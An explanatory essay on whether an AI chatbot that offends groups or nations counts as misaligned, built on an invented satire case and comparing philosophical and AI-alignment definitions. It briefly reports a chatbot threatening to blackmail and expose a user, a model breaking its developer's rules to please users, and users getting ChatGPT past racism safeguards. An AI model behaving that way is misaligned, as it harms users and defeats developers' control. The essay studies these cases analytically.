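# Whether an AI System That Offends Groups or Nations Is Misaligned, and What Value Pluralism Implies

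## Background: alignment, offence and value pluralism

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what specified people want or what specified values require. Researchers disagree about which people and which values, and the disagreement has practical consequences when one chatbot serves users in many countries. A text that one user asked for and likes may insult another user's religion, mock a national hero, or present one state's side of a border dispute as fact. Whether such a text counts as a failure of alignment depends on the definition of misalignment and on older questions in moral and political philosophy, chiefly how offence differs from harm and what follows when values conflict.

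In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot for a comic sketch about a nation's long-dead founder, whose portrait hangs in every classroom in the country. The chatbot writes one in which he is vain, cowardly and lost in his own capital. The user is delighted and posts it online. Within days, the country's newspapers have reprinted it, a minister has demanded an apology, and tens of thousands of people have complained to the developer.

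A chatbot learns how to respond in several stages. Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection, much of it from the web, so the model learns from both reverent and mocking text about the same people. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples of the answers they want. Next, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They pay or ask people, called raters, to mark which answers they prefer, and further training makes similar answers more likely. Written instructions also shape the result. Some guide the raters or the training itself, and others appear at the start of each conversation, hidden from the user. Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, describe an early example, Google's chatbot LaMDA, whose raters worked from a list of things that a "safe" reply should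 avoid. The list included risks of harm, unjust effects on marginalised people, and "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement".

Such a list puts a dangerous falsehood and an unwelcome joke under one heading. Kempt and colleagues object that safety in this sense cannot settle what a chatbot may say. A model could do well on Google's technical measures, such as being specific and well sourced, and still use slurs. A model trained to avoid everything contentious might offend nobody and be of little use. To judge the founder sketch, one needs to know what sort of bad thing, if any, happened to the people it angered.

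### Offence and harm

John Stuart Mill thought that most hurt feelings did not justify coercion. Under the harm principle of his *On Liberty* (1859), society may use power over competent adults against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Mill used "harm" narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, an act harms people when it sets back important interests in which they have rights, while offences tend to be minor and short-lived.

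The same words can be merely offensive in one setting and harmful in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* retells Mill's example of the claim that corn dealers starve the poor. A newspaper may print the claim, but the state may step in if a speaker makes it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because that endangers the dealer. By that standard, the founder sketch is only offensive when read on a screen abroad, but it could contribute to harm if someone read it through a loudspeaker to inflame a street fight between two communities.

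Mill also answered people who count the outrage itself as an injury. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, he describes a religious bigot who, when accused of ignoring other people's religious feelings, replies that they ignore his by persisting in their worship. Mill saw "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone offended that he holds it, any more than between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. The argument covers the user's private enjoyment of the sketch better than it covers the posting, because Mill was defending conduct that mainly concerns the person who engages in it, and a public joke also concerns its audience.

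Mill was not entirely consistent either. He thought the law could forbid some acts in public that it should tolerate in private, because doing them publicly makes them offences against decency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this exception could be broad enough to leave little of the rule.

In *Offense to Others* (1985), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to say when offence can justify a law. His offence principle holds that there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably be effective in preventing serious offence to people other than the actor and is probably necessary, meaning that no other means would work as well without a greater sacrifice of other values. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, reconstructs the reasoning from Feinberg's example of a bus ride to an important appointment, during which fellow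 passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. They set back none of the rider's interests, but they seize her attention, and she cannot get on with her own business until she has coped. Offence is therefore a nuisance, like a neighbour's noise, and a small loss of liberty. It includes disgust, shock, embarrassment and affront to one's beliefs, all of which must be felt, whereas people can be harmed without knowing it.

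Since a free society is full of nuisances, Feinberg weighs them. On one side he puts the seriousness of the offence:

- its intensity and how long it lasts;
- its extent, meaning how many people feel it;
- its avoidability, including whether people exposed themselves to it by choice.

On the other side, Feinberg weighs the value of the conduct, the speaker's motive, and whether the speaker has other outlets. He gives a lot of weight to how easily people can avoid the offence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he would never ban a book for being offensive, because a reader can close it. He also does not think a ban is justified merely because people are upset by knowing that a thing exists. He took a different view of the march that American Nazis planned through Skokie, a largely Jewish community in Illinois. The marchers meant to frighten and insult a particular group of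 people, who could not easily escape the message by staying indoors.

The founder sketch is a mixed case on these factors. A great many people are intensely offended, but the chatbot showed the sketch only to the person who had asked for it, and most of the others came across it in newspapers or only heard that it existed. Satire of a political figure also has some social value. Feinberg would very probably leave the sketch legal. His question about the speaker's purpose is harder to apply. The user may have wanted to be amused or to taunt, the developer had a different purpose, and it is unclear whether the model had any purpose of the relevant kind.

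Both philosophers were asking when a state may coerce. A developer whose chatbot declines to write the sketch imprisons nobody, so it can act on weaker reasons than a legislator needs. Mill wrote that some conduct is inconsiderate without violating anyone's rights, and that the person responsible may be "justly punished by opinion though not by law". A developer may therefore have reason to care about an output even if it does nothing worse than offend.

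Simpson grants that offence can cost people some liberty, but argues that regulating it may make people more prone to take offence and so produce more of it. He separates raw offence, an instant flinch, from processed offence, which comes from brooding on an event and interpreting it. A woman who sees a stranger's genitals flinches in much the same way whether a sportsman's shorts have split or a flasher has targeted her, but what she feels an hour later depends on what she takes the episode to mean. Anger over the founder is mostly processed offence, and official responses could increase it. Simpson's claim about the effects of regulation is a conjecture about law, and whether a company's rules for its chatbot would have the same effect is an open empirical question.

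### Insults, criticism and disputed claims

People use the word "offensive" for different kinds of content, and one sketch can mix them. A line that calls the country's citizens sheep is an insult to people. If a character argues that the founder's one-party rule ruined the economy and that the nation should stop revering him, that is criticism of a belief. A scene that shows the founder ordering a massacre his country's official histories deny makes a disputed claim, meaning one that whole groups or states contest.

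At the end of the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that offence is a bad test of whether criticism of a belief is fair, because opponents take offence "whenever the attack is telling and powerful". A rule against offending would therefore restrict the best arguments most. He thinks the worst kind of invective is to brand those who disagree as "bad and immoral men", which does most damage to people with unpopular opinions because they are few and have little influence. When the dispute is about facts, the grave faults are suppressing them, misstating the case and misrepresenting the other side, though Mill adds that people constantly do these things in good faith.

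An outcry is weak evidence about what went wrong, since a slur, a sound argument and a true sentence can all provoke one. The developer should first check what the historical record supports when reviewing the massacre line, but accuracy is hardly the issue with the line about sheep.

Mockery of the dead founder is harder to classify, because it has no living target but many citizens may hear it as contempt for them. Simpson notes a comparable division in the controversies over *The Satanic Verses*, the Danish cartoons of Muhammad and the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The political mainstream generally regarded the material as fair play, but it violated standards held by some members of a religious minority. In the invented case, the offended people are a majority in their own country but may be a small minority among the chatbot's users and raters, which makes Mill's point about influence relevant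 again.

### Value pluralism

Even if the sketch contains no slur or factual error, the freedom to mock political leaders still counts in its favour and respect for what other people hold dear counts against it. Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and have no common measure.

Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas most closely associated with value pluralism, defined it in opposition to what he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, monists assume that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Berlin rejected these assumptions for questions of value. In his view, liberty can conflict with public order, and mercy with justice, even when people understand both values correctly. No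 value always takes priority, and there is no "common currency" for stating how much of one value is worth how much of another.

A monist utilitarian would reply that freedom and respect matter only for the happiness they bring, so one could in principle weigh the user's enjoyment against the country's distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives a counter-argument from Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option given up. If the two options differed only in how much of a single good they offered, it would be odd to regret choosing the larger amount. A developer that decided rightly about the sketch would still have either suppressed a piece of political comedy or hurt people. Monism is simpler, however, and pluralists have to explain how anyone compares values that share no scale.

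Berlin never fully explained how to choose between conflicting values. On a moderate reading of his view, there is no formula or master value, but people can still judge between values in a particular case. On a radical reading, values cannot be compared at all, and choosing becomes what Berlin sometimes called "plumping". The difference matters when a country complains about a sketch written by an AI system. On the moderate reading, the developer can give reasons for allowing the sketch and refusing a crueller one, while on the radical reading it can cite only its own preference or the habits of the culture it comes from. The moderate reading better fits how people ordinarily deliberate, and it fits Berlin's practical advice to look closely at the concrete situation and put avoiding extreme suffering first.

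Standard training is closer to the monist's view. As Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, RLHF rests on the assumption that a model should fit an average preference. It therefore treats variation among people as noise.

### Relativism and disagreement

Critics have long said that Berlin's pluralism is a form of relativism, but he distinguished the two. He compared relativism to differing tastes in coffee: I like mine white, you like yours black, and there is nothing more to discuss. A relativist about ethics would treat disagreement over human sacrifice the same way. Berlin held that human beings share a core of values, and that their different ways of life lie within a "human horizon" where outsiders can understand the point of a practice even while condemning it. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, similarly holds that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept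 rational limits on what can count as a moral value.

Berlin's defence is incomplete, because being able to understand one another does not by itself rule out relativism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a person who drinks white coffee can easily understand a preference for black. The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguishes the two views more sharply. He says relativists explain away moral conflict by assigning each value to its own people, whereas pluralists find conflict within cultures as well as between them. A relativist could simply say that the sketch is acceptable in the user's country and wrong in the founder's. A pluralist would expect some of the founder's compatriots to want the satire and some of the user's neighbours to find it cruel, and would say that all of them have reason to value both freedom and respect.

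Disagreement alone establishes neither position. A survey showing that two nations hold opposite views does not show that both are right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) makes this point about AI systems that learn values from human data, arguing that what people do or believe does not settle what they ought to do, because they "could be mistaken".

The American political philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that under free institutions, people who reason well and in good faith will continue to disagree about religion and morality. He attributed this to what he called the burdens of judgment: the evidence is complex, people weigh it differently, moral concepts are vague at the edges, and experience shapes how people judge. Unlike Berlin's thesis about values themselves, Rawls's concerns the limits of people's reasoning, so one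 can accept it and still believe in a single true morality that no one can prove to everyone else. For the same reason, a case for toleration need not rest on value pluralism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Gabriel similarly looks for fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, without first identifying the true moral theory.

Whether a nation should laugh at its founder is plausibly a matter of reasonable disagreement in Rawls's sense. But if two countries teach contradictory answers about whether the founder ordered a massacre, one of them is teaching a falsehood, even if sincerely, because that is a question of fact.

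Some definitions in AI research let popularity stand in for evidence. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Under the second condition, if the evidence for a massacre were strong but not conclusive, a government could make denial a reasonable answer by teaching it in schools for a generation. The paper does allow developers to add further restrictions, and it warns that a badly drawn range of answers can create false balance. It also suggests stating how much support or certainty each answer has. In the massacre example, denial could have high support and low certainty.

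## Choosing a definition of misalignment

Some outputs are misaligned under any definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Neither the company nor the user wanted that. The founder sketch is harder to classify, because the user asked for it and liked it.

The review calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, specific communities, or society as a whole", depending on the context. The sketch fits the user's intentions but conflicts with those of the offended community, so classifying it requires deciding which context applies. The definition also requires a propensity, and one sketch among millions of conversations is weak evidence of that, so a judge would have to ask the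 chatbot for similar sketches many times.

More definite accounts are available. They differ over whose wishes count and over whether hurt feelings are a cost at all.

### What the developer wanted

The narrowest definition is intent alignment, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. Under this definition, an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do" (quoted in Korinek and Balwit, 2022, *Aligned with Whom?*). In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano names the designer as the person whose wishes matter. He also worries that people will come to equate alignment with inoffensiveness.

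The country's objection therefore does not by itself make the chatbot misaligned. The sketch is aligned if the developer wanted a chatbot that satirises any politician on request, but the same sketch may be misaligned if it comes from a rival's chatbot that was meant to leave national founders alone. Christiano accepts this result. He expects that once the technical problem is solved, developers will make different choices about political comment, customers will pick the systems they like, and legislators will decide on restrictions.

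The rival's sketch is only possibly misaligned because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. If the rival's instruction was to respect national symbols and the model failed to recognise a dead politician as one, it was trying to comply and made a mistake. But if the model represented the rule correctly and wrote the sketch anyway because its training had rewarded pleasing the user, it would be misaligned. The sketch could be identical in both cases, so a reader could not tell them apart from the output alone. Christiano also concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "trying" to an AI system.

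Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers a related definition that relies less on motive. Misalignment occurs when a system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers", and the paper interprets "knowingly" broadly. The harm must have an intrinsic cause, meaning something in the system or its training process that the system could in principle have predicted, and the designers must be unwilling to endorse that cause. By contrast, if an AI tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody had told the AI about the funeral, the paper classifies the joke as a mistake rather than misalignment.

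The founder sketch is only partly like the funeral joke. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data very probably included text about the country's reverence for its founder, so that cause is intrinsic. But the chatbot had no information that the user would publish the sketch, and publication turned a private joke into a national grievance. The definition also requires harm, so a developer who agrees with Mill that hurt feelings are usually not harm would have to call the failure something other than misalignment, even if it had expressly forbidden such sketches.

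Korinek and Balwit use "direct alignment" to mean that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, even if this harms others. It can fail when the operator works out what it wants, when it conveys this to the system, or when the system turns the goal into actions. In one of their examples, a man called Mark has a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, he set too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he finds out about it and carries on, the model is doing what he wants and the failure is a social one.

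The recommendation model is the same in both versions. Likewise, whether the sketch is a failure of direct alignment depends on facts about the developer. The developer's public reaction is poor evidence of those facts, because any company has reasons to claim to be dismayed once a minister demands an apology. The instructions it wrote before the scandal are better evidence.

### Offence as a kind of harm

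*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes avoiding offence in its definition of alignment. It calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The first requirement under "harmless" is that the AI "should not be offensive or discriminatory", which covers insinuation and hidden bias as well as open insults. The researchers chose the three words because they are simple and memorable, and they thought a broad definition would help measurement by encouraging testers to try all kinds of challenges.

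The sketch is helpful, since the chatbot performed the task. Honesty mostly does not apply to a comic scene where the founder gets lost, although the massacre scene could give readers a false belief if the historical record does not support it. The sketch appears to fail on harmlessness, and this failure outweighs its helpfulness because the AI is supposed to attempt a task only if doing so is not harmful. Read literally, the definition required the chatbot to refuse or to write something gentler, even if the developer was happy with the sketch.

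Askell and colleagues immediately qualify the literal reading by noting that what people consider harmful varies across individuals and cultures and depends on the request, the user, the time and the place. The sketch may be harmless among the user's friends even though it is an outrage in the founder's country. They add that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined, which leaves the developer to answer the hard part of the question.

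Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, paraphrase the clause as a requirement that the AI "should not cause offence", but causing offence is different from being offensive. A sober, well-sourced paragraph about a massacre can cause great offence without being offensive in tone or purpose. If causing offence is the test, the number of complaints settles the matter, and the rule is open to Mill's objection that powerful criticism offends most. Testing whether the text is offensive requires someone to judge it, and the definition does not specify by whose standards.

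An appendix to Askell and colleagues' paper defines alignment more abstractly, as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. Some conflicts arise within one person's interests, as when an honest answer will hurt the user's feelings. Askell and colleagues regard these as superficial, because one can ask what serves that person best overall. But a single AI very probably "cannot be maximally aligned with any two different humans", since they will want at least some incompatible things. The user prefers a biting sketch to a refusal and the minister prefers the refusal, so any response makes the chatbot more aligned with one and less aligned with the other. The appendix leaves open which people an AI should be aligned with and how it should combine their rankings.

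Gabriel and Keeling argue that combining rankings may be the wrong procedure anyway, because it may be wrong to settle a dispute by weighing interests where people have rights. If the user has a right to mock a politician, the user keeps that right however many citizens are annoyed. The same reasoning would protect the citizens if the sketch violated a right of theirs, such as a right against discrimination.

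### Costs to third parties

Gabriel and Keeling replace the pair of operator and machine with four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They count a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours

- itself at the expense of the user or of society;
- the user at the expense of society;
- the developer at the expense of the user or of society;
- society at the expense of the user.

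They also call a system misaligned *simpliciter*, meaning without qualification, when it harms the user or society and nobody gains. Suppose a pupil asks the chatbot for a plain summary of the founder's life and it calls the founder a coward, although neither the pupil nor the developer wanted an insult. If the insult does any harm, the chatbot is misaligned *simpliciter*.

The requested sketch may favour the user at the expense of society, since it amused the user by insulting a country. But a refusal could favour society at the expense of the user. The account's example of this is technology that unduly limits a user's freedom for a collective goal. Under this account, a chatbot can therefore count as misaligned for being too timid as well as for being too rude, whereas the clause against offensiveness only encourages caution. If the developer had encouraged outrageous comedy to attract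 customers, the sketch would also favour the developer at society's expense.

The list deliberately leaves out some combinations, such as a system that favours the user at the developer's expense. Gabriel and Keeling think this may be a commercial problem but not necessarily an ethical one. If a developer loses subscribers over the sketch, that alone does not show that its chatbot is misaligned. Intent alignment gives nearly the opposite result, because under that definition the developer's wishes, not the public's, determine whether a system is aligned.

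The definition depends mostly on the word "disproportionately". Gabriel and Keeling want societies to decide what is disproportionate using principles that come out of a fair process. Until then, anyone applying the definition has to decide whether offence is an "expense" at all. The chapter notes that several commentators rely on something like Mill's harm principle, and it quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who favours "broad bounds set by society" with user choice inside them. If only harm in Mill's sense counts, the sketch does society little or no harm. The chapter's own list is wider, since it includes "negative externalities", a term from economics that could cover mass distress.

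A second difficulty is that "society" is singular. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that there are many societies, but leave their separate claims to later work. The founder case depends on those claims, because the sketch may infuriate the founder's society without bothering the user's.

Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. An externality exists when a system affects people without their agreement and the beneficiary does not compensate them. The offended citizens fit that description if their distress counts as a loss of welfare. Social alignment requires developers to balance externalities against benefits as society would choose, not to eliminate them.

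In an ideal version, a social welfare function would score every possible response, but the choice of function could reverse the verdict. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's wellbeing, so tens of thousands of small hurts could outweigh one user's delight. A maximin function counts only the wellbeing of the worst-off person affected, who might be a dissident in the founder's country with few other ways to laugh at the government.

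The ideal also assumes that society has a complete and consistent ranking of the options, which it usually doesn't. Korinek and Balwit recall the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century discovery that majority preferences can form a cycle. Most people might prefer writing the sketch to writing a toned-down version, the toned-down version to a refusal, and a refusal to writing the sketch. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining individual rankings reliably avoids this problem, short of letting one person dictate.

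They therefore use a more modest working definition, under which a system violates social alignment when it makes a choice that society generally agrees it should not make. Where society disagrees, the system has no instruction to follow or break. They apply this test separately to groups, countries and the world, and expect less agreement in larger populations. Nearly everyone in the founder's country may object to the sketch, which would make it misaligned there. Worldwide there is probably no agreement either way, so the definition doesn't settle whether the sketch is misaligned at that level.

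People in the user's country may instead agree that writers should be free to mock whom they like. Korinek and Balwit's closest comparison is a company whose improved AI can take a great deal of business from a competitor. The AI is still socially aligned because national and international norms permit competition. Similarly, a country that protects satire treats the hurt feelings of those satirised as a real harm that its norms allow people to cause.

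### Misaligned with whom

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that such divided verdicts should be expected because misalignment is always relative to a principal, a person or body on whose behalf the system acts or whose interests it affects. On this view, a chatbot can be well aligned relative to one principal and badly aligned relative to another at the same time, so a claim that it is "misaligned" is incomplete unless it names the principal.

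LaCroix borrows the idea from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee. Problems arise when the agent's incentives differ from the principal's or when the principal cannot see what the agent is doing. LaCroix applies this to AI and identifies three sources of misalignment, called axes.

The objectives axis concerns the gap between the developer's actual goal and the goal it trains the system on. LaCroix's example is predictive policing. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but the system learns from arrest records, which partly measure where police have been. It sends more officers to heavily policed districts, which leads to more arrests there. In the founder case, the developer may want a chatbot that people everywhere can accept, but train it on what a particular group of raters finds funny.

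A system can be misaligned on the information axis even if its objective is right. The people in charge may be unable to check the system's outputs, observe its workings or learn its weaknesses before they rely on it. A developer with no staff who read the country's language might not notice a cruel sketch until the newspapers printed it.

The principals axis concerns whose interests count. LaCroix distinguishes shareholders, defined broadly to include users and regulators as well as companies, from stakeholders, whom the system affects. The two groups overlap, but the most serious cases arise when they differ. The delighted user is a shareholder, and the citizens who never opened the chatbot are stakeholders. A perfect objective and full transparency would not remove their disagreement.

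The axes can be analysed separately, but they interact in practice. For instance, adding the citizens to the list of principals makes it harder to write down one objective for the chatbot. LaCroix predicts that alignment will become harder as systems grow more general, reach more settings and affect more varied people, and presents this as a structural claim and not a theorem. It is plausible that a chatbot that writes comedy in every country is harder to align than a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

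LaCroix calls alignment *simpliciter* "incoherent" for sufficiently complex systems, meaning that such a system cannot be fully aligned on every axis for every relevant principal. Gabriel and Keeling use the Latin word differently, to describe a harm that benefits nobody, so the two views need not conflict. LaCroix could accept that such harms occur while adding that they are misaligned relative to the people they hurt. The two views still differ in emphasis. Gabriel and Keeling hope that shared principles can produce one overall judgment about the sketch, whereas LaCroix welcomes fair procedures but thinks they cannot remove poor objectives or missing information. LaCroix prefers to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

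Because the account is relative, it is more useful for identifying a disagreement than for resolving it. If the chatbot is aligned with the user and misaligned with the minister, the developer still has to decide whether to change it.

### Misalignment as a probability

LaCroix also argues that, for complex objectives, nobody can measure degrees of misalignment even in principle. A metric that captured the gap between the real goal and its stand-in could be used to build a better stand-in, and no such metric exists. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, avoid this problem by instead measuring conflict between the goals that people and AI systems already hold.

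They adapted a model of public controversy. The population can contain humans and AI systems, and in each "problem area" an agent holds at most one goal. Any two goals have a conflict value from 0, fully compatible, to 1, fully incompatible. Misalignment is the probability that two different agents, picked at random, hold incompatible goals. If all the goals exclude one another, the formula is

**misalignment = (sum of 2ab) ÷ (N × (N − 1))**

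where N is the number of agents, a and b are the numbers holding two different goals, and the sum runs over every pair of goals. The 2 is there because the two agents can be picked in either order.

If 90 of 100 people want chatbots never to mock the founder and the other 10 want them to do it on request, the score is 2 × 90 × 10 ÷ (100 × 99) = 0.18. An even split would score about 0.51, so 0.18 indicates moderate conflict.

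Adding one chatbot makes 101 agents. If it refuses to write the sketch, it joins the 90, and the score is 2 × 91 × 10 ÷ (101 × 100) = 0.180. If it writes the sketch, it joins the 10, and the score is 2 × 90 × 11 ÷ (101 × 100) = 0.196. The chatbot's choice changes the score little because 4,950 of the 5,050 pairs consist of two people. Those pairs include 900 conflicts whatever the chatbot does, and the chatbot adds 10 if it refuses or 90 if it writes the sketch.

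The chatbot conflicts with 10% of the people if it refuses and with 90% if it writes, which is nine times as many. The score for the whole population, however, mostly reflects disagreement among the humans, and the larger the population, the less a single AI affects it.

The insult in the pupil's summary shows how misleading the score can be as a judgment on an AI. Suppose all 100 people agree that the chatbot should not have added the insult. The only conflict is then between the chatbot and everyone else, so the score is 2 × 100 × 1 ÷ (101 × 100) ≈ 0.02. By this measure, the chatbot would appear far better aligned than one that sides with 90% of a divided public, even though all 100 people disagree with it.

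Counting each running copy of the chatbot as an agent would give the chatbot more influence, but it would also distort the score in a new way. If 100 copies join the 90 people who oppose the sketch, the score falls to 2 × 190 × 10 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.095. The score almost halves because the copies agree with one another, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The model can still serve its own purpose. Kierans and colleagues think anyone trying to align AI must first face the fact that humans are not aligned with each other, and the score describes that misalignment. The score also works better in small groups. In one of their examples, the agents are a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation system, so the AI belongs to two of the three pairs. With the goals and conflict values the researchers assigned, misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, where everyone gains from a quick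 order, and 0.42 for household goods, where the system tempts the customer into impulse purchases.

Someone judging the chatbot should instead measure the share of people whose goals conflict with the chatbot's. Where conflict is partial, this becomes the average conflict value between the chatbot and each person. They should also measure it separately for each group, because a chatbot that conflicts with 10% of people overall may conflict with every member of a minority. The population's score is still useful background. If people are split 90–10, no single answer can bring the chatbot's conflict below 10%, so it would be unreasonable to blame the developer for not reaching zero.

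Even the better quantity only measures how many people the system conflicts with. If 90 out of 100 people wrongly deny that the founder ordered a massacre, a truthful chatbot conflicts with 90% of the group. The model also does not account for differences in power, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, so a minister and a prisoner count equally.

In the full model, misalignment depends on importance weights as well as the number of agents. Each agent has a weight from 0 to 1 for each problem area, based on how much the area matters to it. The model multiplies the conflict between two agents by the geometric mean of their weights, which is the square root of their product. The researchers chose this mean because it reduces the effect of a conflict in which one side cares a lot and the other cares little.

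The weights are similar to Feinberg's measure of an offence's intensity, and they can change the result. Suppose the 90 opponents of the sketch barely care and have a weight of 0.01, while the chatbot and the 10 supporters, perhaps exiled satirists, have a weight of 1. If the chatbot refuses, its weighted conflict with the people is 10 × √(1 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.10. If it writes the sketch, the figure is 90 × √(0.01 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.09. Writing the sketch now causes slightly less conflict than refusing, although it was far worse on a simple count.

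The weights call for caution for two reasons. First, an agent's weights can add up to more than 1 across problem areas, so a group loses nothing by claiming that every issue matters to it as much as possible. Second, the AI has its own weight. If a developer set the chatbot's weight on the founder to 0, the geometric mean would be 0 for every pair that includes the chatbot, and the measure would show no misalignment with even the most distressed citizen. Anyone judging the AI should therefore weight each conflict by how much it matters to the person and leave out the AI's weight.

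### Where the verdicts part

The right definition depends on what whoever is judging the system wants to find out. A developer that wants to know whether its instructions work needs intent alignment, and the opinion of the founder's country is irrelevant to that test. A regulator in that country needs a definition that includes third parties, because a chatbot can follow its developer's instructions perfectly and still do something the whole country objects to.

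The table compares three versions of the founder case. In the first, the developer allows satire and the user asks for the sketch. In the second, the user asks for the same sketch but the developer has forbidden it. In the third, the chatbot adds an insult to the pupil's summary, though nobody wanted one.

| Definition | Sketch requested, satire allowed | Sketch requested, satire forbidden | Insult nobody wanted |
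|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Aligned | Misaligned, unless the model was trying to comply and erred | Misaligned, unless the model was trying to comply and erred |
| Helpful, honest and harmless | Helpful, but fails the clause on offensiveness | Same; the ban changes nothing | Fails on helpfulness and offensiveness |
| Gabriel and Keeling's four parties | Misaligned only if the user gains disproportionately at society's expense | Same; the developer's annoyance is not enough | Misaligned *simpliciter* if it does harm |
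| Korinek and Balwit's social alignment | Misaligned in the founder's country, aligned where norms protect satire, no verdict worldwide | Same, but direct alignment also fails | Misaligned wherever people generally agree against it |
| LaCroix's relative alignment | Aligned with user and developer, misaligned with offended citizens | Aligned with the user only | Misaligned with all of them |
| Kierans and colleagues' population score, 90–10 example | 0.196 | Almost the same; the developer is one more agent | 0.02 if all 100 people object |
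| Share of people in conflict with the chatbot, same example | 90% | 90% | 100% |

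## Weighing the case for and against calling offence an alignment failure

Whether the founder sketch is an alignment failure depends on the definition of alignment, so anyone who calls offence an alignment failure has to argue for a definition that includes it. Most of the arguments on either side concern issues such as a developer's control over its system or the reputation of a research field, rather than hurt feelings.

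### Loss of control

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the writer Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that its offensive outputs should worry even people who did not mind the offence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from making racist statements.
2. Users got it to make them anyway.
3. A developer that tries very hard to prevent an output and fails does not control its system.
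4. Some future AI systems will do work in which a single failure could be disastrous.

He concludes that the racist outputs revealed a serious alignment problem.

Alexander compares ChatGPT with an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. The researchers had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. Alexander guesses that every further 6,000 would halve it again. If so, 30,000 examples in total would cut the rate to 1/32 of its original level, and no number of examples would bring it to zero. ChatGPT could also describe its own rules well and then break them, so being able to describe them was evidently not enough to make it follow them.

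The argument supports calling the sketch misaligned only if the developer had forbidden it. If the developer allowed satire, the first premise is false. The content of the output hardly matters, since a developer that wanted savage comedy and could only get gentle jokes would also have failed to get the behaviour it wanted. A chatbot's refusal to insult anyone may annoy a user, but it is probably evidence that the developer is in control.

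Critics can attack the third premise by arguing that a developer may tolerate occasional rude outputs because they do little harm, much as a shop tolerates some theft, and might prevent failures far more reliably where the stakes were high. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar say they think offensive text from a plain chatbot is more like a lapse in social media moderation, which usually does little damage, than a breach of software security, which can be catastrophic. Their comparison helps this reply, though they accept that it may stop fitting as AI systems gain autonomy. Alexander anticipated part of the reply. He would have worried less if the companies had a better method in reserve, but the people he asked admitted that the companies had none. The control argument therefore succeeds where a developer made a real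 effort to prevent the offence, but it exposes a fault in the training method rather than in the insult itself.

### People who never chose the system

The founder's compatriots did not choose the chatbot and gained nothing from the sketch, but it offends them. If a system is aligned only when it takes account of everyone it affects, a system that ignores these people is misaligned. Korinek and Balwit's concept of social alignment relies on a premise like this.

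Opponents can reject that premise, because most products affect bystanders. A loud motorcycle wakes a whole street while doing exactly what its owner wants, and people deal with it through noise laws without saying that the motorcycle has malfunctioned. On this view, the country's complaint is a matter for legislators. That is a reasonable point about the word "misaligned", but the citizens' own legislature may have little power over a foreign developer. Customer choice will not protect them either, whatever the failure is called, because switching to another chatbot, as a dissatisfied user can, does not stop a stranger from requesting the sketch.

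A narrower argument avoids the dispute about bystanders. Developers commonly offer one chatbot to everyone. If it treats members of some group as inferior, it serves them worse than it serves others, so it fails at the developer's stated purpose. Narayanan and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would produce offensive stereotypes when given only the words "Two Muslims walked into a". A Muslim user who wanted help with a story could have met those stereotypes without asking for an insult.

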